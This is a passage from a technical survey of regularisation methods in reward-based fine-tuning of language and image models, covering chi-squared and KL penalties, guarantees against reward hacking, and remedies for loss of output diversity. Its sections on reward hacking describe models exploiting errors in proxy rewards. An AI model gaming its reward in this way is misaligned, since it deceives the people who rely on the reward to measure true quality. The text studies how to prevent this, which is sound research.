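χ²(p‖p_ref) = E_{x∼p}[ p(x)/p_ref(x) ] − 1.

Suppose a model moves 0.001 of its probability onto a set of outputs that has total probability 10⁻¹² under the reference model. Those outputs become 10⁹ times as likely. The model's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.02, but its χ² divergence is about a million.

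This divergence limits how far any average can move. Writing the change in the average of a function f as a sum over the reference distribution and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

| E_p[f] − E_{p_ref}[f] | ≤ √( Var_ref(f) · χ²(p‖p_ref) ).

The bound requires only a finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed errors. In the example, the proxy reward has variance 1 under the reference model, and the bound allows a gain of 1,000, almost exactly what the model achieves. So if the errors are small on the reference model's outputs, which is roughly what reward-model training aims for, a model with a small χ² divergence from the reference model can exploit them only to a limited extent.

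Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation with the true reward is positive on the reference model's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference model. (A model past its peak but still better than the reference is over-optimised without counting as hacked.) Let c be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference model. The proxy then equals c times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance 1 − c². Applying the bound to that error gives

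true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) χ² ) ] / c.

With c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees no true gain. The weight on √χ² is √(1 − c²), so a more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this weight as σ√(1 − c²) for a proxy with standard deviation σ.

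This guarantee covers only small departures. A model with a KL of 10 nats, the target in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, has a χ² of at least 22,000. With c = 0.8, its proxy reward would have to rise by 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Setting the weight also requires estimating c by measuring the true reward on a sample of outputs.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw's group penalises divergence between the trained and reference models in both the situations they reach and the actions they take. A small change in action probabilities can lead an agent into different situations, which a penalty on actions alone may miss. They estimate this divergence with a second network trained to tell the two models' behaviour apart. They report a higher true reward than with the usual penalty on actions in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose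 regulation and language-model training. Chi-squared divergence also tended to be less sensitive than KL to the penalty's weight. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL has the same weakness with heavy tails even when it measures situations as well as actions.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply chi-squared to direct preference optimisation. Their method combines it with KL. If the penalty is β times the sum of KL and half of χ², setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

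r(x) = β ( w + log w ) + constant, where w = p(x)/p_ref(x).

DPO has log w where this formula has w + log w, so the change takes one line of code, but it has a large effect on the optimum. Suppose one output is as probable as under the reference model, and a second output's reward is higher by 10β. The second output becomes about 22,000 times as probable as under the reference model with KL alone, and about nine times as probable with the mixed penalty.

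The theoretical advantage is that training needs less data. For KL-based methods, known guarantees depend on how well the preference data cover every model that training might consider, including bad ones. Huang and colleagues prove that their method needs good coverage only of the model one hopes to match. If there is too little data for a large improvement, the method should still do nearly as well as the best model the data cover, and never much worse than the reference model.

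The proof assumes that labellers follow the same preference model as in Stiennon and colleagues' work, in which each answer has a single score. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a guarantee this strong is impossible for more general preferences. They compare the method with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, but describe the work as primarily theoretical.

The stronger penalty also suppresses good outputs that are rare. In the earlier example, a correct answer had a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, with β = 0.05. The KL optimum gives that answer 99.8% of the time, while the optimum under the mixed penalty gives it about 18 times in a million. Chi-squared therefore suits an unreliable reward but is a poor choice when a program can check the answer.

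### Penalising only doubtful images

A uniform penalty in image training has a similar drawback, because it restrains real improvements along with false ones. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) penalises only the images whose reward looks unreliable. Each image's doubt score is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If the training reward is for legible text, an image that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a doubt score of 0.7. The KL penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest doubt scores.

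The method also replaces the reference model with the current one when the KL passes a threshold or after a set number of updates. A third component gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. PickScore and HPSv3 are preference models that were not used in training. The two GRPO variants do not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

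| Training reward | Method | Score on the task | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | Text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| Legible text, 600 steps | GRPO, no penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| Legible text, 600 steps | GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| Legible text, 600 steps | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
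| GenEval, 2,000 steps | GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GenEval, 2,000 steps | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

On legible text, GARDO matches the unpenalised model's task score with no loss of general quality. On GenEval it prevents most of the quality loss, but its HPSv3 score still ends below the base model's. Without the diversity component, HPSv3 on GenEval was only 8.61, so selective penalties and reference updates do not provide all the protection. The uniform penalty gave the best general quality in both tasks but lower task scores. Part of that shortfall is due to shorter training, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval by training longer with a uniform penalty.

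A counting test shows more clearly that a uniform penalty can suppress generalisation beyond the training prompts. He's group trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested them on prompts for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO succeeded 9% of the time with β = 0.04 and 28% with no penalty, while GARDO reached 38%.

They also found that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation makes reward hacking worse. When all the images in a group score almost the same, the division turns meaningless differences into strong training signals. Removing the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 on the text task, which was far from enough to solve the problem.

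GARDO relies on the other reward models to expose an error. If all three give high scores to over-saturated colours, GARDO will not treat an over-saturated image as doubtful. The paper also counts Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among its unseen measures, although GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise, so PickScore and HPSv3 are better evidence.

### Flattening the reward

An image reward can also go wrong because tiny changes to the pixels raise it sharply, as in adversarial attacks on image classifiers. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, address this without a KL penalty. They replace the reward of an image with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it, which they approximate by one step of length δ against the gradient:

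r( x − δ ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖ ).

An image whose high score depends on an exact pattern of pixels loses most of that score after the step. The method also makes a similar small change to the generator's weights before computing each update.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preference model HPSv2 and measured sharpness as the drop in reward after such a step. As sharpness rose during training, PickScore and ImageReward tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Sharpness and the two scores could all change as training proceeds, so the correlations do not show that sharpness caused the decline.

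The comparisons with and without flattening are better evidence. The table gives scores on a standard set of prompts for four methods that use the reward's gradient. HPS v2.1 belongs to the same family as the training reward.

| Base model | Method | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRaFT-LV | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.06 → 0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.03 → 0.27 |
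| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.54 → 0.67 |
| SDXL | DRTune | 30.04 → 31.58 | 22.49 → 22.61 | 0.80 → 0.94 |

Every score improved, including HPS v2.1, so flattening does more than restrain training and may give the generator more useful gradients. The gains on PickScore are mostly small, and each update needs an extra gradient through the generator. Flattening also cannot correct a broad preference, such as one for brighter images, because a small step barely changes such a reward.

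### Repairing the limit on updates

*GRPO-Guard* traces part of the over-optimisation in flow models to the clipping that should limit each update. In Flow-GRPO, the ratios between new and old step probabilities are biased. They never exceeded the upper clipping limit, so clipping never stopped an update that made a highly rewarded step more likely. Ratios fell below the lower limit almost only at the last denoising step. GRPO-Guard corrects the bias so that both limits apply about equally often at every step.

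One experiment compares this repair, GRPO-Guard, with a KL penalty of weight 0.04 on the legible-text task. It measures image quality with a combined score from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, none of which is the training reward. Adding the penalty to Flow-GRPO slowed learning substantially. GRPO-Guard without the penalty learned faster than penalised Flow-GRPO, and with the penalty it still had a higher combined score. In a separate test without KL penalties, people compared 100 pairs of images and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's to the baseline's for overall quality.

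The experiment used only one penalty weight, 0.04, which may have been too high. GRPO-Guard also used a learning rate of 0.0001 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a third of the baseline's, which could account for some of its stability. Even if the limits on each update work, a long run could still reach images that exploit the reward.

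## Loss of diversity

After reward training, a model often gives much the same answer or picture every time. One possible cause is that training failed to reach the tilted distribution p*. The other is that p* is itself narrow, in which case better optimisation would only make the outputs more alike. The ratio formula from the derivation of p* shows how narrow it is:

log( p*(a)/p*(b) ) = log( p_ref(a)/p_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β.

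GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to attribute much of the loss of diversity to the objective. If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the target makes the higher-scored one e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. When the reward is learned from comparisons, a gap of 0.1 means that labellers prefer the higher-scored output only 52.5% of the time, so the target almost eliminates an output that nearly half of the labellers would have chosen.

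If both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which output wins. In one of the group's examples, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. They are equally likely under p* when

β = (1 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.132.

The more common output remains the more likely one until β falls below that value, when the better output overtakes it. The trained distributions switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts. Below about β = 0.06, the better output is more than ten times as likely as the other.

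If two answers have equal rewards, β has no effect on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a question has one wrong answer and two correct ones, with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1.

| | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| p* at β = 1 | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| p* at β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
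| p* at β = 0.01 | practically 0 | 90% | 10% |

At β = 0.1 the correct answers have nearly all the probability, but the common one is still nine times as likely as the rare one, and lowering β further does not change that ratio. A small bonus of 0.1 for the rare answer, perhaps for brevity, would make it about 2,400 times as likely as the common one at β = 0.01.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the target p* is at least as likely as the reference model to answer each question correctly, so its pass@k is at least as high for every k. If a trained model's pass@k falls below the reference model's, the target is not the cause.

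### Positive probability is weak protection

The KL penalty guarantees that p* can produce everything the reference model can, a property called full support, but this does not rule out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to insert errors into steps of mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. Both models have a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which the paper presents partly as a way to avoid mode collapse.

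Full support is a much weaker property than diversity. If all rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then Z is at most exp(r_max/β), so

p*(x) ≥ p_ref(x) exp( −(r_max − r_min)/β ).

This lower limit is positive wherever the reference probability is. But with rewards between 0 and 1, it is only about 1/22,000 of the reference probability at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the reference probability, so an output at that limit would never be sampled in practice.

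The paper also relies on the KL penalty making the objective strongly concave, so each player has a single optimal distribution against a fixed opponent. This helps with convergence, but that distribution can still put nearly all its probability on one output.

### Narrowing during training

Training can make a model narrower than p*. As in the comparison with early stopping, plain gradient ascent on the reward favours the more common of two equally good outputs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rate at which the ratio changes in a softmax model with a separate score for each outcome:

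d/dt log( p(a)/p(b) ) = p(a) A(a) − p(b) A(b),

where A is an outcome's reward minus the current average.

Under this equation, by the time the wrong answer in the three-answer example has fallen to 1%, the common correct answer has risen to 98.6% and the rare one has fallen from 1% to 0.4%. The ratio between the two correct answers grows from 9 to about 240, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise.

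Sinha and colleagues claim that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but their theorem's objective has no KL term. With a correct reverse-KL gradient, r(a) − β log(p(a)/p_ref(a)) replaces the reward. Training then settles only when this quantity is the same for every outcome, which happens at p*. In the example, the ratio would first rise above 9 and eventually return to it. The update that restores the rare answer is proportional to that answer's small probability, so the return can be slow, and a training run may well end before it is complete.

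GX-Chen's group observed this kind of narrowing when they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the original model favoured. The target p* keeps the original ratio between the two numbers, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from the target. Optimising the objective correctly therefore does not explain this result, although GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as the natural consequence of doing so.

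Sinha's group found a similar result on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both destinations early on but, even with an entropy bonus, then went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. An exactly optimal policy with an entropy bonus over whole paths would have reached the two in a ratio of 35 to 7.

Narrow outputs can therefore come from the target distribution or from training. The target is itself narrow when rewards are graded and β is small. When rewards are equal, it preserves the reference model's imbalance, and any further narrowing comes from training.

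### Forward KL and other divergences

When KL is a penalty alongside a reward, its direction changes the target distribution. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", but these labels describe fitting a restricted distribution, such as the single normal curve in the earlier example, to a fixed target. They therefore don't imply that a forward KL penalty would preserve variety.

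To derive the optimum already given for K3 in the loss, which penalises forward KL, drop the terms that do not depend on p. What remains to maximise is

Σₓ [ p(x) r(x) + β p_ref(x) log p(x) ], subject to Σₓ p(x) = 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) equal to a constant λ gives r(x) + β p_ref(x)/p(x) = λ, so

p(x) = β p_ref(x) / (λ − r(x)).

Probabilities must be positive, so λ must exceed the highest reward, and exactly one such λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model here too.

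The same is true of a much larger family of penalties. An f-divergence averages a convex function of the probability ratio w = p/p_ref:

D_f(p‖p_ref) = Σₓ p_ref(x) f(w(x)), with f(1) = 0.

Choosing f(w) = w log w gives reverse KL, −log w gives forward KL, and (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL of each distribution from their midpoint, has f(w) = ½[w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2)]. At the optimum, every output with positive probability satisfies

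r(x) − β f′(w(x)) = λ.

If f is strictly convex, this equation determines w(x) from r(x). Answers with equal rewards therefore have equal values of w, so no penalty of this kind can even out their probabilities. The penalties differ in their effect on worse answers, as the three-answer example shows at β = 0.1.

| Penalty | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
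| Reverse KL | 0.04% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Forward KL | 8.9% | 82.0% | 9.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon | less than a millionth of 1% | 90% | 10% |

The forward KL penalty covers more of the reference distribution, but here the extra coverage consists of wrong answers. Forward KL is more useful with graded rewards. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes about 200 times as likely as the other under forward KL and e¹⁰⁰ times as likely under reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon penalty removes the wrong answer more thoroughly than reverse KL does. When w is small, it acts like a reverse KL penalty with half the weight.

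A forward KL penalty also offers less protection than a reverse one, because it does not directly penalise outputs that the reference model never produces. Suppose the reference model always gives answer A, which earns a reward of 0, and never gives answer B, which earns 1. At β = 0.2, the forward-KL optimum gives B 80% of the time, while a reverse KL penalty would exclude B entirely. Allowing B is useful if it is a good answer that the reference model missed, but dangerous if its high reward is an error in the reward model.

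### Rehearsing old answers

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL for the fall in pass@k when models are trained on mathematics and database queries. They report that models trained with reverse KL, or with no KL term, still solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. Models trained with reverse KL also wrote solutions in a single style, while those trained with forward KL used several.

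To counter the loss of diversity, DPH-RL changes the divergence and also treats easy and hard questions differently. Before training, it samples several answers to each question from the reference model and sorts the questions by how often those answers are correct. On questions the reference often gets wrong, the model trains on reward with no divergence penalty. On questions the reference nearly always gets right, the model trains only to stay close to the reference, using a stored correct answer and either forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The reference model does not have to run during training.

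With forward KL, the loss amounts to supervised training on the stored answer, and it keeps falling as that answer becomes more probable. If each question has only one stored answer, a model that always repeats it has the lowest loss, so variety has to come from differences between questions. The Jensen–Shannon loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model gives the stored answer the same probability as the reference did.

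Li and colleagues report that both versions improve pass@1 and pass@k compared with GRPO and reduce forgetting on other tasks, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. This is good evidence for rehearsal but weaker evidence about the direction of the KL, because ordinary GRPO also does not sort the questions, and its K3 term, placed in the loss, already has the gradient of a token-level forward KL. The more important difference may be that GRPO computes this term on texts from the current model, while DPH-RL trains on texts from the reference, including kinds of answer that the current model no longer writes.

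DPH-RL does nothing to keep the model close to the reference on the harder questions, which is risky with a learned reward. The paper's theorem guarantees extra improvement only if the stored answers are better on average than the current model's, so the guarantee no longer applies once the model's answers are equally good.

### Raising the reward of rare good answers

Since no f-divergence can balance equally good answers, a remedy has to change the reward or penalise something else. Adding an entropy bonus with weight η to the reverse KL penalty changes the optimum to

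p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^{β/(β+η)} exp( r(x)/(β+η) ).

With β = η = 0.05, the ratio between the two correct answers falls from 9 to 3. But the bonus flattens the whole reference distribution, so it also raises the probability of implausible text.

GX-Chen's group apply the correction only to good outputs, in a method called mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA). They set a threshold for a good reward and choose as an anchor z the good output that the reference model finds most likely. Every good output y then receives the reward

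r(z) + β( log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y) ).

Substituting this into the formula for p* gives every good output the same weight, p_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). Outputs below the threshold keep their original weights. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the rare correct answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, and each correct answer ends up with almost exactly 50% of the probability. In training, the anchor comes from the current batch, so the change takes only a few lines of code.

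In many MARA runs on the task of choosing 1 or 2, the model learned to give each number almost equally often, in the correct format. The group also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward. In the table, RLOO is the policy-gradient method that MARA modifies, and the held-out reward comes from a second reward model. "Distinct answers" is the number of functionally different responses to a prompt.

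| Method | Held-out reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain on that measure. Neither version recovers the semantic diversity lost in training. In a search for drug molecules, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task but did not clearly increase broader structural variety.

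MARA's target distribution ignores the reference model's probabilities among outputs above the reward threshold. All these outputs are equally likely, whether they barely pass or score highest, strange texts included. Strange texts can far outnumber natural ones. If ten sensible answers and a million nonsensical ones all pass the threshold, more than 99.99% of samples from the target are nonsense, however improbable the nonsense is under the reference model. MARA therefore suits tasks with a reliable check and is risky with a reward model that may score some bad texts highly.

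### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead remove the advantage that common outcomes have during training. They divide each outcome's reward by its current probability and treat the result as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The outcome's score then changes at the rate

r(a) − p(a) Σₒ r(o),

which is zero when p(a) = r(a)/Σₒ r(o). Non-negative rewards therefore lead to outcomes in proportion to their reward. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer disappears and the two correct ones get 50% each. A KL penalty on top of this pulls the result back towards the reference model.

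The method estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it appears in the group of samples for one prompt. An outcome that does not appear gets no credit. With groups of 16 samples from the three-answer reference model, the common correct answer appears at least once in 78% of groups and the rare one in 15%. Their expected credit is therefore in the ratio 5 to 1, which is closer to equal than 9 to 1. The method also sets a floor under the estimated probability, because dividing by a tiny number destabilises training.

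They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which many answers fit the evidence and all the valid answers are known. The table gives the share of valid answers each trained model found. FlowRL is another method designed to match a reward-based distribution.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
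| GRPO with inverse scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On causal graphs, groups of 4 samples gave only 17.6%, hardly better than plain GRPO. With the floor at 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%, so a larger group does not reliably help.

The molecule results are harder to trust. On the ALL-AMIDE task, the standard method REINVENT found about one molecule with a reward above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while inverse scaling found 1,478. In GX-Chen's experiments on a task with the same name, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. The two set-ups must differ, and REINVENT may have been an unusually weak baseline in the newer comparison with inverse scaling.

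Inverse scaling removes much of the preference for better outcomes. A thousand outcomes with a reward of 0.1 would together receive 99% of the probability, leaving 1% for a single outcome with a reward of 1. The result also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward in the three-answer example brings the wrong answer back to 20% but does not change p*. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so "in proportion to reward" has no clear meaning for them. The method also requires a way to tell when two samples are the same outcome, which is easy for a graph or a molecule but difficult for an essay.

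### Rewarding images for being different

Images from the same prompt are almost never identical, so image methods measure similarity instead of counting repeats. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, introduce DRIFT, which combines three changes to GRPO. (This is a different Liu group from the one behind Flow-GRPO.)

1. Generate twice as many images as needed for each prompt, and keep a subset of close neighbours whose rewards contain fewer outliers.
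2. Add noise to the numerical representation of the prompt during training, with more noise in the early denoising steps.
3. Give each finished image a bonus for how much it differs from the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim. Limit the size of the bonus, normalise it separately from the main reward, and add the two advantages.

The diversity bonus changes the optimal model, although the paper claims it does not. The paper defines the bonus at each denoising step as the change in diversity d, in a form known as potential-based reward shaping. When these bonuses are added up over a path, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀ d(finished image) − d(starting noise), where γ is a discount factor and T the number of steps. The usual guarantee that such shaping preserves the optimum requires this total to be the same for all paths from the same start, but here it depends on the finished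 image. This dependence allows the bonus to affect the optimal model's diversity.

DRIFT's experimental gains are real but smaller than they appear from the headline figures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, DreamSim diversity at matched reward was 0.469 for DRIFT, 0.444 for GARDO and 0.401 for GRPO with a KL penalty, compared with 0.647 for the original model. The largest reported gain, 81%, is for generalised recall, which measures how much of the original model's range the new images still cover. DRIFT scored 0.172, where the original model scores 1, and the other trained models scored between 0.069 and 0.139, so DRIFT still lost more than four-fifths of the range. With HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT's generalised recall was 0.088, slightly below that of GRPO with a KL penalty.

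DRIFT uses extra computation because it discards half the images it generates, and its filter can remove an unusually good image along with the bad outliers. A large diversity weight also made the main reward rise more slowly. Adding noise to the prompts during training helped, but adding it only at generation time made no noticeable difference.

### Penalties on the whole distribution

Passaro and colleagues treat such bonuses as part of a general method, distributional functional rewards (DFR). Their objective keeps the KL penalty and adds a second one:

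E_{x∼p}[r(x)] − μ Φ(p) − β KL(p‖p_ref).

Φ is a convex measure of the whole output distribution, such as its Fréchet distance from the reference model's, and μ is its weight. Let Φ′(p, x) be the rate at which Φ rises when a little probability moves to x. Moving a small amount ε of probability from y to x changes the objective by ε times the difference between the values at x and y of

r(x) − μ Φ′(p, x) − β log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ).

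At the optimum no such move can help, so this expression has the same value for every output. Solving for p gives

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp( r_eff(x; p*)/β ), where r_eff(x; p) = r(x) − μ Φ′(p, x).

This is the usual tilted distribution with an effective reward in place of r. The effective reward depends on the optimum, so one cannot compute it in advance, and training instead evaluates it on the current model's samples. The gradient of the first two terms of the objective is E[r_eff ∇log p], so any policy-gradient method can treat the effective reward as an ordinary number, without differentiating through a feature network.

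For DreamSim diversity, let z(x) be the normalised features of image x, and let Φ be half the squared length of their average. The added reward is then −z(x)·E[z(x′)], which lowers an image's score when it resembles the model's other images. According to Passaro's group, DRIFT's bonus is the same reward. For MMD, the added reward is

E_{x′∼p}[ρ(x, x′)] − E_{y∼p_ref}[ρ(x, y)],

where ρ is a power of the distance between two images in the generator's own compressed representation. The first term pushes the model's samples apart, and the second pulls them towards the reference model's samples. The Fréchet version penalises changes in the mean and covariance of image features.

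Unlike an f-divergence, these penalties can change the ratio between equally good outputs. Suppose the three answers have completely unrelated features, so that the DreamSim reward for each answer is minus its own probability. With β = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the optimal model gives the common correct answer 65% of the time and the rare one 34%, compared with 90% and 10% without the extra penalty. The wrong answer's probability also rises, from 0.04% to 0.7%, because the penalty favours any uncommon answer, correct or not.

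The group added each reward to RAM, a fast method that trains on finished images mixed with fresh noise and already penalises differences between the model's velocity and the pretrained model's. The table compares checkpoints at the same task reward, using the strongest RAM penalty with which all three training runs reached that reward.

| Task | Method | FID from the pretrained model | DreamSim diversity |
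|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.96 | RAM | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| GenEval 0.96 | With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| GenEval 0.96 | With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| GenEval 0.96 | With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 |
| Legible text 0.96 | RAM | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| Legible text 0.96 | With MMD | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| Legible text 0.96 | With Fréchet distance | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| Legible text 0.96 | With DreamSim | 136.1 | 0.224 |

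The DreamSim version raises diversity by 29% on GenEval, recovering about 40% of the drop RAM caused from the pretrained model's score of 0.302. The evaluation uses a different branch of DreamSim from the reward, but both branches learned from human judgements of similarity, so the DreamSim version probably has some advantage on the diversity measure. The Fréchet version has a similar advantage on FID. The MMD version gives cleaner evidence because its reward uses no feature network. It improves both diversity and FID on GenEval, but on legible text its gain in diversity is within the variation between runs.

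DFR makes each training step 3–9% longer and usually needs more steps than RAM at the same β. Developers also have to tune μ together with β. The MMD and Fréchet versions pull the outputs back towards the pretrained model, so they needed a smaller β to reach the required reward on the legible-text task. The DreamSim version does not, and it increased diversity on that task without bringing the images closer to the pretrained model's.
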